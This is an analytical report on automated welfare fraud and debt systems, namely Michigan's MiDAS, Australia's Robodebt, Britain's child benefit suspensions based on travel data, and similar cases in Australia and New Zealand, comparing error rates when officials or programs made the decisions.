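The best-known figure for MiDAS, 93%, is the share of reviewed cases in which the agency found no fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* reported it at an earlier stage of the review, when the agency had re-examined only some of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965. According to the Associated Press (2017), the computer had handled these cases alone.

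If all 22,427 cases in the first batch were among the 40,195 computer-only cases in the final count, the agency must have reversed about 74% of the others to end up at 85%. The first batch would then have been unusually bad, and people who quote 93% as the error rate for the whole period would be overstating it. But the agency may have moved some cases from one group to the other between announcements. In May 2017 it counted roughly 28,000 cases with some staff involvement and just over 20,000 without. By August it counted 22,589 with an investigator and 40,195 without.

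### Why findings with staff involvement failed

A 44% reversal rate is far better than 85%, but it is still poor for cases that had supposedly gone to an investigator. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency explained some of the failures in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), halfway through its review of this group. By then it had reviewed 14,454 cases and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%.

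| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals | Approximate cases | Work missing from the original case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency had averaged wages over the quarter | 72% | 4,950 | Getting weekly wages from the employer |
| Claimant supplied new information | 15% | 1,030 | Reaching the claimant |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | 515 | Reopening the case |
| No overpayment | 5% | 340 | Checking that there was a loss before alleging fraud |
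| Judges returned the case | 0.5% | 34 | Varied |

Most of the failures came from averaging, a method that staff had applied or accepted, and fewer came from scattered mistakes in individual files. Without the roughly 4,950 findings based on averaging, the agency would have reversed about 1,920 of the remaining 9,500, or 20%.

The 15% is a smaller but more basic failure. Reviewers reached these claimants two years or more after the events, and the claimants gave them information that changed the outcome. An official might have learned the same thing by calling them before the agency accused anyone. The 7.5% had sent in their information too late for the original decision, but the agency kept the fraud finding even after it had the evidence on file.

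The 5% of cases with no overpayment are the hardest to excuse, because a person can't have committed fraud to get an overpayment that didn't exist. In at least some of these cases, an official could have found this by checking the agency's own records.

The court's account helps explain why the staff missed so much. They could make fraud findings themselves, but they used the same logic trees as MiDAS, which treated a missing reply as intentional fraud. In Michelle Davison's case, employees' names appear beside almost every step. The agency sent her questionnaire to an address where she says she no longer lived, and the post office returned the notice that followed. She then gave the agency her new address by phone. It didn't resend the questionnaire, and about two weeks later it issued another fraud finding. She won a late appeal in 2017.

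The 44% figure therefore comes from cases with a weak kind of investigation. Staff had to treat a claimant's failure to respond as proof of fraud and average earnings as actual wages, so they could correct a mistake only where the rules allowed it. An official who could call the employer and reject the program's finding might have done much better, but the Michigan figures include no cases handled that way.

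Administrative law judges, who hear appeals against the agency, reversed or modified its decision in 41% of cases in the 12 months to September 2016. This figure is not directly comparable with the 44%, because it covers every kind of dispute, counts partial changes, and includes only people who appealed. The agency pointed out that hearings often bring out facts it had never seen. That is a fair defence of the officials who made the decisions, though an investigator's job is to look for such facts earlier.

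### How far the comparison holds

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random. Its *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the cases involving staff as ones that had also included contact with the claimant. The computer-only group therefore probably held more people who never replied, and the groups may have differed in other ways. Nobody knows whether both groups started with the same mix of real and false cases. If they did, the error formula implies that investigators were about seven times as likely to confirm a real fraud case as a false one.

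It is also unclear what counted as staff involvement. The software contractors argued in court that human examiners had decided at least four of the five claimants' cases. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee opened the file and typed in answers that Pak had written on paper two years earlier, and MiDAS issued the findings about four hours later. If the agency counted cases like his as having staff involvement, some of the 22,589 cases in that group were investigated no more than the fully automated ones.

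The data also omit some of the investigators' work. The review covered only people who had received a fraud penalty, so it left out cases where an investigator looked at a flag and dropped it. The 44% figure would be the same whether investigators spared thousands of people this way or hardly anyone.

The review also left out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that judges affirmed fraud in only 8% of appeals, and treats the other 92% as the system's error rate. People who appeal are not typical, so the 92% is only a reversal rate for appeals. The missing appeals can't explain the difference between the two groups. Even if all 4,955 had been staff-involved cases that judges overturned, the reversal rate for that group would rise only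 to about 54%.

Another weakness is that the agency reviewed its own findings. It had a reason to uphold them, because reversals meant refunds, which came to more than $20.8 million. It also had reasons to reverse them, since it had new leaders, a critical congressman and a court settlement to satisfy. One rule clearly raised the reversal rate. After the federal Department of Labor disallowed averaging, reviewers reversed an averaged case unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers were hard to persuade to do so. The agency was right to drop these cases, given the burden of proof, but some of the 72% may have been real frauds that it could no longer prove.

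The agency said that in most of the reversals, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In the May figures, averaging was the main problem and the overpayment itself was in doubt. Those figures cover only cases that involved staff, which made up less than a quarter of all reversals, so both accounts can be true if most of the computer-only reversals were made because the person had not intended fraud. The agency published no similar breakdown for the computer-only cases.

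If the agency is right, 85% is the error rate for fraud accusations, and the error rate for the underlying debts was lower. The distinction matters because removing the finding of intent cancels four-fifths of the bill for someone with a 400% penalty. Without that finding, Cahoo would have owed at most $7,095 and would not have been accused of fraud.

### What replaced automatic findings

Judges began throwing out MiDAS findings in the spring of 2014, but the agency kept the automatic process running for more than a year. Its director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, had the process switched off around August 2015 after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. The federal Department of Labor told her the following month that an automated system could not make such findings.

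Since then, the agency has said, trained staff investigate and decide every fraud case, and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. A state audit in April 2016 concluded that the agency still needed to explain its accusations better, as FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported. Michigan later passed a law banning fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

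MiDAS stayed in use but went back to flagging claims. When it received conflicting information, it could mark a payment to be stopped, open a case and send a questionnaire, according to *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's reply to state auditors. The reply also gives figures for investigations, mainly into unreported pay and people who were not really unemployed.

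| Year | Investigations opened | Fraud penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4,506 | $36,756 |
| 2019 | 7,782 | $372,250 |
| 2022 | 14,899 | $3,941,645 |
| 2023 (part of year) | 30,938 | $12,474,874 |

During the MiDAS period the agency issued roughly 3,100 fraud findings a month. In 2018 it opened about 375 investigations a month, and many of those presumably ended without a finding. Some of the fall may reflect lower unemployment or a narrower definition of a case, but one would expect a drop of this size when each accusation needs an official's time. The agency attributed the later growth to more data matching and better replies from employers, and by October 2023 it had also added nearly 50 temporary investigators. The growth suggests that an agency can investigate in large numbers if it pays for the staff. The figures don't include how many of the new findings were right.

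In March 2020 Michigan's unemployment agency moved its entire investigations division to other work to cope with pandemic claims, and it didn't restore the division until late May. An outside report estimated that the state paid $2.7 billion to $2.8 billion on claims that probably involved impostors between March and October 2020, almost all of it in the first 90 days of the pandemic. The lack of investigators was only part of the cause, because a programming error had also let payments go out before the usual fraud screening.

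Michigan still has the problem that MiDAS was supposed to solve. *Reform Michigan unemployment insurance*, from the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, puts improper payments at 20.7% of the total over three years, compared with 14.4% nationally. Underreported earnings from part-time jobs accounted for 28% of these improper payments, or about $121 million. Improper payments also include underpayments and cases of missing paperwork, so the category is much broader than fraud.

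In 2022, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency chose the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS. The old system's online accounts were still in use in November 2025, when the agency invited employers to preview the new system, MiUI (*Employers can get an early look at UIA's upcoming computer system*, 2025). Employers' tax functions moved to MiUI in February 2026. According to Michigan Public's *Michigan, 13 other states suing Trump administration over termination of unemployment funding* (2026), the federal government has taken back about $4.2 million of Michigan's modernisation grants, and the state is suing.

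Benefit claims have since moved to MiUI as well, after a week-long shutdown to transfer claimants' records, according to CBS News' *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system*. During its own records transfer, MiDAS appears to have lost some of the evidence that would have cleared people.

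## Australia's Robodebt scheme: averaged income in place of investigation

Like Michigan's agency, which averaged wages when it had no weekly figures, Centrelink averaged income from Australian tax records over periods of up to a year. According to Justice Beach's Federal Court ruling on compensation, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Centrelink unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. Officials handled the cases for part of that time and a program handled them for the rest, but the averaging continued throughout. The harm to people from removing the investigator can therefore be examined separately from the harm caused by the loss of evidence.

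### From the pilot to the online system

Since 2010-11 Centrelink had been storing the matches its officers did not get to. In early 2015 the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, proposed to review all of them. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 report, the department would save money by no longer using its legal powers to get records from employers and by requiring claimants to find the evidence themselves and enter it on a website.

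Staff first tried the approach on 2,600 people in the 2015 pilot. For 1,000 of them, the department compared averaging earnings before a phone call with averaging them during the call. For the other 1,600, call-centre staff calculated debts on the phone and passed the harder cases to a processing team. The department recorded how many cases ended in a debt, how many people accepted the tax office's figure and how many appealed. About 2% appealed, fewer than usual. These measures would not reveal a wrong debt that the person had accepted or ignored. The pilot's final report is dated 25 August 2015, eight weeks after the department had begun using the method on 100,000 more cases.

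Those cases made up the interim phase, which began on 1 July 2015. Centrelink wrote to each person about the discrepancy and asked them to call. The letter was no longer a legal notice, but it warned that Centrelink would use the tax office's information if it heard nothing within 21 days. If someone didn't reply, or gave an incomplete answer, an official averaged the tax figure by hand.

The online system started in July 2016 with about 1,000 cases and opened fully that September. Centrelink planned 783,000 interventions for that financial year, 39 times the old yearly number. The system sent a letter and then a reminder. If the person still hadn't gone online by the deadline, it averaged the income figure from tax data, calculated the debt and issued the demand. People who logged in could enter their pay for each fortnight, and an official stepped in only at certain points, such as when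 the system rejected an entry. Until 20 January 2017, the first letter gave no phone number for the compliance team.

After a surge of complaints, the department revised and renamed the system in February 2017. It sent the first letter by registered post and allowed 28 days from delivery for a reply. By August 2017 it was also assigning an official to cases in which the person hadn't replied, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), a document from a later lawsuit over one of the debts. Those officials still used averaged income, as did the programme that replaced this one for new reviews in November 2018.

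| Period | Who decided when the person didn't reply | Usual evidence of fortnightly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | Official | Employer's payroll records |
| July 2015 to mid-2016 | Official | Averaged tax figure |
| Mid-2016 to early 2017 | Program | Averaged tax figure |
| August 2017 to late 2018 | Official | Averaged tax figure |

### How averaging produces a false debt

Suppose a warehouse worker named Daniel earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. He then loses his job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, when he earns nothing. In this example, the first A$150 earned in a fortnight doesn't affect the benefit, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents. Daniel truthfully declares no earnings and gets the full benefit.

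The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Over 26 fortnights that averages A$1,000 each, including the fortnights when Daniel had no work. The program then works out how much benefit he should have lost:

(A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$425 a fortnight

A$425 × 13 fortnights = A$5,525

Daniel owes nothing but receives a demand for A$5,525. If he hadn't responded, the original online system would also have added a 10% fee, bringing the total to A$6,077.50.

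Reporting his income accurately wouldn't have kept Daniel from being flagged either. The 2017 version of the system chose cases by multiplying a person's earnings for the year by the share of the year they had spent on benefit, then comparing the result with the earnings they had declared. For Daniel, it would have compared A$13,000, half his yearly pay, with the zero he reported. The comparison already assumed steady earnings, so it could flag someone whose benefit and tax records were both correct.

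The real system averaged income between the employment dates that the employer had given the tax office, which didn't always span a full year. If Daniel's employer had reported the right leaving date, the system would have assigned all A$26,000 to the fortnights he worked and calculated no debt. It could produce a false debt only if the dates were wrong or if pay varied between the correct dates.

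In one case the Ombudsman describes, Ms H left a job in November 2010, but the tax data showed her working there for the whole of 2010-11. The system averaged her pay over the year, and she received a debt notice for A$5,874.53 covering two employers. Centrelink had contacted the employer in December 2010 and recorded when she left, so it had held the evidence for nearly six years. The first official to reassess her case missed this and decided she had worked the full year. A later reassessment reduced the debt to zero.

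Uneven pay causes the same problem even if the dates are right. If Daniel keeps his job all year but earns A$2,000 only every other fortnight and claims benefit in between, averaging again produces a false debt of A$5,525. Justice Murphy, who approved the first compensation settlement, said it should have been "obvious" that many people on benefits don't have stable earnings (The New Daily, *‘Shameful chapter’*, 2021).

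Averaging can also hide a real debt. Suppose a student on benefit all year earns A$300 every second fortnight and declares none of it. Under the same rule, she should have lost A$75 of her benefit in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$975 in total. Her average income is A$150 a fortnight, which equals the exempt amount, so the program finds no overpayment. The Ombudsman asked the department how often averaging made debts too large and how often too small, but the department had done no modelling.

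### What happened when officials recalculated

Ms C, another claimant in the Ombudsman's report, was studying in 2013 while receiving benefits and doing casual work for several employers. She says she reported her changing income as required. When a letter arrived in October 2016, she logged in and agreed with the total amounts, but didn't know how to correct the fortnightly figures. The system gave her a debt of A$4,386.09.

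She asked for a reassessment in November. One former employer had closed and another had archived its records, but she later provided payslips and other evidence. In December, before anyone had finished the reassessment, a debt collector demanded the full amount. She eventually agreed to pay A$500 at once and A$80 a week. An official then mistakenly marked the case as completed, so she received a letter saying she owed nothing. Staff told her the letter was wrong.

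In January 2017 Ms C wrote to a minister that she had lost her job because of the stress and had been having suicidal thoughts. Thirteen days later, an official finished the reassessment and cut the debt to A$507.55, which was A$7.55 more than the A$500 she had agreed to pay up front.

The Ombudsman describes similar reductions for five other people.

| Claimant | First debt | After reassessment |
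|---|---|---|
| Ms C | A$4,386.09 | A$507.55 |
| Ms H | A$5,874.53 | A$0 |
| Mr S | A$3,777.43 | A$0 |
| Ms G | A$2,914.20 | A$610.07 |
| Ms D | A$2,203.24 | A$332.21 |
| Ms B | A$1,441.64 | A$267.51 |

The six debts fell from a total of A$20,597 to A$1,717, a reduction of 92%. These people had complained, and the Ombudsman picked their cases to illustrate problems, so the typical debt was probably less inflated. For four of the six, the data match had found a real overpayment, but Centrelink's first demand was roughly five to nine times too large.

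### The dispute over the 20% figure

The Ombudsman rejected 20% as Robodebt's error rate because that figure was the share of people who were found to have no debt after they explained the discrepancy, and the manual process had produced a similar result. The Ombudsman was also satisfied that the debts were accurate based on the information the department had when it made each decision.

The Ombudsman was right about what the 20% counted, but that figure isn't enough to establish the error rate. If Centrelink writes to 1,000 people and 200 clear themselves, the error rate also depends on how many of the other 800 owed money. Some would have checked their payslips and found that they did. Others would have been like Ms B, whose debt went through because she didn't answer letters that Centrelink sent to her parents' address while she was overseas.

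About 20% of people cleared themselves under both the manual process and the online system, but this doesn't show that the two worked equally well. The Ombudsman suspected that the lower-risk cases in the online system included more discrepancies that weren't debts. If so, more than 20% of people should have been able to clear themselves online, and the unchanged share could mean that the website was failing to clear people whom an officer would have cleared. The published figures don't compare cases of equal risk, so they can't show whether this happened.

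A debt can be accurate "based on the information" held and still be wrong, because this standard covers the arithmetic but not the accuracy of the earnings figure. Daniel's debt of A$5,525 meets the standard, since the program correctly applied the benefit rule to earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight.

The Ombudsman partly recognised this and recommended that the department test a sizeable sample of debts, including those of people who had never responded. Such a test could have produced a real error rate if staff had obtained payroll records for everyone in the sample. Justice Beach notes that a later public inquiry found that the Ombudsman's report had been "procured by deception" involving the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. That is another reason to give little weight to the report's reassurance about accuracy.

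### Officials who averaged by hand

During the interim phase, an official worked on the case of anyone who didn't reply to Centrelink's letter, but this didn't help them. In Daniel's case, the official would have reached the same A$5,525 as the program and, without payroll records, couldn't have discovered that he had been out of work. Centrelink did most of the harm to people who didn't reply when it stopped obtaining those records, before it automated anything.

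People who did reply had more to lose from automation, because in the interim phase all of them spoke to an officer who could listen to an explanation and tell them what to do next. The online system replaced that conversation with a series of screens. Ms D had payslips and a diary of her hours, but she couldn't work out how to enter her fortnightly earnings, so she accepted the tax office's figures. After she asked for a reassessment, she says, she got a text message at 2 a.m. saying the department had upheld the debt. Mr S, a casual security guard, confirmed his yearly total because it was correct, not realising that the system would average it. An officer on the phone could probably have prevented both debts.

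The size of each effect is unknown because the Ombudsman gives no reversal rates for the interim phase. Even with those rates, a comparison would be difficult because the two sets of cases differ in risk.

A program with good evidence of earnings might have calculated debts more accurately than an official using averages. The Ombudsman found that the online system could calculate debts accurately if someone entered the correct pay for each fortnight. Finding out the correct pay was the hard part, and Centrelink had left it to the claimants.

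### Deanna Amato's debt

The case that ended the scheme also involved a decision made by an official using averaged earnings. Deanna Amato worked for a café throughout 2011-12 and earned A$24,811. She started a full-time course in February 2012 and became eligible for Austudy, a student benefit, on 21 March. In September 2017 Centrelink wrote to her about a discrepancy, at an address she had left in 2014.

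An official took over the case in February 2018 and left phone messages for Amato on two consecutive days. Less than an hour after the second message, the official entered her yearly earnings into an averaging tool. Dividing A$24,811 by 366 days gives A$67.79 a day, or A$949.05 a fortnight. This average replaced the income she had reported each fortnight while on benefit. Centrelink's instructions allowed officials to rely on those reports only if they could verify them in a conversation with the claimant.

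The result was a debt of A$2,924.28 and a penalty of A$291.10. The debt exceeded the A$2,882.20 Centrelink had paid her for the whole period, because the official had included a fortnight for which she received nothing. The file contains a tick to indicate that the official had checked her record, including her payment history.

In September 2018 the government took Amato's tax refund of A$1,709.87. She learned of this from her accountant in January 2019. She rang Centrelink, and an official did a quality check, found the extra fortnight and reduced the debt to A$2,504.42, but left the averaged earnings in place.

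Amato sued in June 2019. The next month the department used its legal powers to demand records from her employer and her bank, and both replied within two weeks. The records showed that Centrelink had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by A$486.64 over two others. The department waived the A$1.48 and returned the money it had taken. Requesting payroll records from employers had been a normal step in investigations before July 2015.

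On 25 November 2019 the government conceded that it had acted unlawfully when it used averaging to raise the debt, added the penalty and took the refund, according to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented Amato. Two days later, Justice Davies made orders that both sides had agreed to. The decision-maker had "no probative material" to support the assumption that Amato had earned the same amount every fortnight, according to the orders quoted in The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*.

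Because of the agreement, the court never held a full hearing on the scheme. But the orders identified the problem as a lack of evidence. That problem would have been the same whether an official or a program did the averaging, so having an official sign off on each debt wouldn't have made the scheme lawful.

### What the Royal Commission found

In August 2022, the government set up a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). Its findings, which Justice Beach quotes, show that officials had doubts about averaging before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law required debts to be based on actual fortnightly earnings and that averaging might not comply. There was separate policy advice that debts calculated this way might be wrong.

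In February 2015 a memo told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. By 3 March, officials' draft proposal to Cabinet said no change was necessary, didn't mention averaging, and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet approved the scheme on that basis. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, knew the plan relied on averaging. In its view, he "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by failing to ask why the legal warning had disappeared.

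The commission also described pressure to save money. The government expected the wider package, which included other checks on benefits, to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Morrison had called himself a "welfare cop", and the government often mentioned honest mistakes and fraud together. The commission concluded that a "pervasive sense of pressure" had spread down through management in both departments.

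The commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at the start of 2017, when it had become apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. It found that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, instead used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, and called this an abuse of power. Averaging continued for almost three more years, even though tribunals repeatedly rejected it.

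These findings make it hard to describe Robodebt as a software failure, because the program did what its designers intended and officials had pointed out the central flaw before anyone built it.

### How many people were affected

Published figures for the size of Robodebt vary because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 783,000 | Interventions that Centrelink planned for 2016-17 |
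| 648,000 | Members of the class action in 2021 |
| 433,000 | People from whom the government unlawfully claimed debts |
| 381,000 | People from whom it recovered money |
| 126,571 | People who received debt notices from the online system in 2016 |
| 116,000 to 125,000 | People who registered for the 2026 settlement |

The New Daily's figure of 648,000 is larger than the 433,000 in Justice Beach's ruling, presumably because the class action included people who received a letter and then supplied their own earnings. Any debts they had were not based on averaged income. There were about 116,000 registrations according to the ruling, while Garbutt-Young reports about 125,000 in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The court accepted late registrations until May 2026, which may explain the difference. None of these figures counts debts, and one person could have more than one.

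Some of the 433,000 people did owe money. The settlement has a category for people who, when Centrelink later recalculated their debts properly, turned out to owe at least as much as the government had recovered from them. Others, like Amato, owed almost nothing. The ruling doesn't give the number in each group, so it can't provide the error rate missing from the argument over the 20%.

On average, the government claimed about A$4,070 from each of the 433,000 people. It recovered A$751 million, or 43% of the total.

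### Compensation

The government agreed to pay A$112 million in the first settlement, including legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. When Justice Murphy approved it in June 2021, he wasn't convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and he thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy.

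The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action used them to seek an appeal, alleging that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The parties settled before any court ruled on the allegation.

On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach approved the new settlement, which provides a further A$475 million in compensation. The government will also pay up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. A company that helped fund the appeal receives A$35 million of the compensation.

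Under the settlement, people who repaid some or all of an unlawful debt can generally choose a fixed payment of A$1,750. Others, including those who never paid anything, can receive A$1,000 if they show that an averaged debt caused them loss. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who developed such an illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. The judge said there were many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts.

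The fixed payments should be complete by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028. People who choose an individual assessment must supply evidence of their losses, in some cases from a decade ago. One objector told the court that many of those affected had been too poor to get medical help at the time and so have no records of the harm.

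## Payments stopped before anyone investigates

The Robodebt and MiDAS schemes mostly demanded repayment of money people had already received. In an automatic suspension, the agency instead withholds the next payment when a system flags a case, before an official has investigated. If the flag is wrong, the person eventually receives the withheld money.

When an agency suspends a payment before investigating, only the claimant loses from delay. An agency that keeps paying during the enquiry loses money each week if the claimant turns out to be ineligible, so it has a reason to finish quickly.

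### Britain's child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. Between August and October 2025 it suspended payments to 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested they had left the country. The most detailed account is the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

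A parent can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so HMRC can keep paying a family for years after it has moved abroad. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, holds passenger details that airlines must send it before each international flight. To find such families, HMRC proposed to compare these details with its list of claimants, although the Home Office warned that travel data alone couldn't establish where someone lived.

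In a pilot from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly selected claimants. The Home Office identified those who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced HMRC staff then checked payroll tax records and dropped 527 of the 4,183 matches because the claimant seemed to still have a job in Britain. HMRC suspended the other 3,656 claims and then found 61% of them ineligible. The remaining 39% had lost their payments despite being entitled to them.

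HMRC thought the 61% justified immediate suspension, since its other Child Benefit enquiries found fraud or error in only about 50% of cases.

### How a holiday looks like emigration

Suppose Ruth Mercer, the invented school kitchen worker, has two children and takes them to Spain for a week. They fly out and come home by ferry. HMRC's data covered only flights, so it shows Ruth leaving but not returning. After 12 weeks she counts as a possible emigrant, and her recorded absence keeps growing while she is at home.

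Travel records can mislead in other ways. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so a parent who cancels at the last minute because a child is ill can appear to have left. Someone who flies out of Belfast and returns through Dublin crosses the land border into Northern Ireland without creating a record of their return. About 800 of the claimants whose payments HMRC suspended lived in Northern Ireland. Some travel records were incorrect or belonged to someone else.

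The wider rollout also covered five years of travel, compared with 12 months in the pilot. HMRC hadn't planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun. A longer period makes it more likely that a return journey will be missing from the records. Some enquiries concerned children born after the parent had supposedly emigrated.

### The payroll check HMRC dropped

A payroll check would probably have cleared Ruth, because her employer was still paying her every month. But at a workshop in May 2025, HMRC staff moved this check from the start of the process to the end. A minister later said in a written answer that HMRC had excluded the check "in order to streamline the process" (UK Parliament, 2025).

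According to the National Audit Office, HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff instead. Reading payroll records takes some judgment, for example to tell wages from an occupational pension, and HMRC considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff. It went ahead with the suspensions anyway. No senior official was responsible for approving the change, and HMRC did not formally assess the risk.

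| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Claims suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (61%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (39%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by a payroll check after suspension | None | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still open | None | 628 (3%) |

The share of suspended claimants whom HMRC later cleared rose from 39% to 59%. Dropping the payroll check explains only part of the rise. Running the check first would have spared 5,327 people from suspension, but about 48% of the remaining suspensions would still have affected eligible claimants. The longer travel period may explain some of the rest.

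Another explanation, according to HMRC, is that some of the people it cleared may have been ineligible. After complaints began, it let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and its later payroll check was less thorough than the one in the pilot.

The figure for ineligible claims is also uncertain, because HMRC ended payments to people who didn't reply. By January 2026 it had found 1,109 claimants non-compliant and had another 5,600 open cases in which it assumed that people who hadn't replied had left the country, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). Many probably had left, but a parent who never saw the letter wouldn't have replied either.

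Early figures greatly understated the problem. BBC News' *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reports that HMRC told MPs it had confirmed about 15% of the claimants as still eligible by the end of October. The other 85% included thousands of people whose cases nobody had finished examining.

HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, had decided to suspend each payment. In the week beginning 20 October, staff opened 5,240 enquiries. Before suspending a claim, HMRC checked a few things, such as whether the claimant had died or was a government employee posted abroad, but it didn't look for evidence that the claimant was living in Britain. So although a person suspended each payment, the investigation still came afterwards.

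### What claimants had to prove

Claimants had a month to show they lived in Britain. Those who had travelled to a European Economic Area country, probably the majority, received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. It asked for documents such as payslips, a child's birth certificate and letters from a doctor and a school. HMRC hadn't tested the form or asked its own customer service specialists to help design it.

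HMRC learned of the problem in mid-October and stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. It apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and restored payments to those with evidence of a job. It had finished 76% of the enquiries into eligible claims by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, which left about 1,000 eligible families waiting into the new year.

HMRC couldn't tell the auditors how long, on average, families had gone without payments. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. HMRC took the low number of complaints as a good sign, but families who got their arrears may have been too tired to complain.

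### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework sets penalties for jobseekers who miss required tasks, such as applying for jobs and attending interviews. The most serious penalty is cancellation of the payment. The flag in this system is a record of missed tasks, which may be accurate but doesn't include the person's reasons for missing them.

Until 2022, decision-makers had to cancel or reduce payments when a jobseeker persistently failed to meet the requirements. A change in the law that year required a person to consider the jobseeker's circumstances first, according to Michael West Media's *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled*. The agencies didn't add this step to the "predominantly automated" system, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, so it went on cancelling payments under the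 old rule.

Between April 2022 and July 2024 the system cancelled payments to 964 people in this way, according to Wong and Mitchell's *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (August 2025) found the cancellations unlawful. It also mentions 45 automated cancellations under a related provision. The Ombudsman thought losing the payments was likely to have had a "profound, if not catastrophic impact".

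The 964 cancellations were unlawful because no official used the discretion that the law required. If officials had considered each person's circumstances, some people might still have lost their payments, but nobody knows how many. So, unlike the child benefit figures, the 964 cases don't measure factual errors.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which is responsible for the framework, paused these cancellations in July 2024. The Ombudsman found that the department had also failed to establish a Digital Protections Framework, which the 2022 law required as a safeguard for automated systems. An independent review by the consulting firm Deloitte described the computer system as "increasingly unstable", according to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*. Adding the missing step alone might therefore not make the system reliable.

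A second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), covered how the agencies were putting the cancellations right and how they supervised decisions by employment service providers. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations promises to remove automated decisions where the law requires a person to decide. It also promises to compensate people harmed by an unlawful cancellation, after considering their circumstances at the time. Officials should have considered those circumstances before the payments stopped, in some cases more than three years earlier.

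### New Zealand's suspensions in 2026

New Zealand's case also involved an automated process, but according to the official findings, other factors were mostly to blame. A law passed in 2025 required the Ministry of Social Development, from 2 March 2026, to review certain payments at least every 52 weeks. Clients receive a form with the details the ministry holds and must confirm or correct them by a due date.

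The Ministry of Social Development's statement *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Bill* (2025) describes a plan to automate parts of this process. A program would send the form, renew the payment if the client confirmed that nothing had changed, and suspend it if the client didn't reply. After another eight weeks without a reply, it would cancel most payments. If a client reported a change, a member of staff would take over. The law required the ministry to stop the payment when someone missed the deadline, so an official would have had to do the same.

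The Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) identifies two failures. The first was that the law didn't exempt the Winter Energy Payment, which many pensioners and veterans receive to help with heating. The government had never meant to include this payment in the new process, but without an exemption, 16,270 people wrongly lost it.

An employee queried one of these suspensions on 30 April, two days after the winter payments began. Over the next three months, staff and clients who kept asking about them were told that the system was working as the law intended. Senior managers didn't find out about the problem until 13 August, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m*. Nobody had connected the queries or taken them to someone who could change the rule.

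The second problem was unprocessed paperwork. The ministry had expected about a third of those who responded to report a change in their circumstances, but about 80% did. Only around 46% of reviews came in online, according to Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS*. Staff couldn't keep up, and some payments stopped "despite people providing the information we requested", a manager said in the Otago Daily Times' *People missed out on benefit payments after second MSD error*.

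The backlog led to suspensions for 2,460 people on a main benefit and 11,990 receiving supplementary help, such as money for housing. Some people belong to both groups, so the numbers can't be added together. The average arrears were NZ$390 for a main benefit and NZ$140 for supplementary help. Some clients lost nothing because staff fixed the problem before their next payment. The ministry had to go through 51,000 files by hand to establish these figures.

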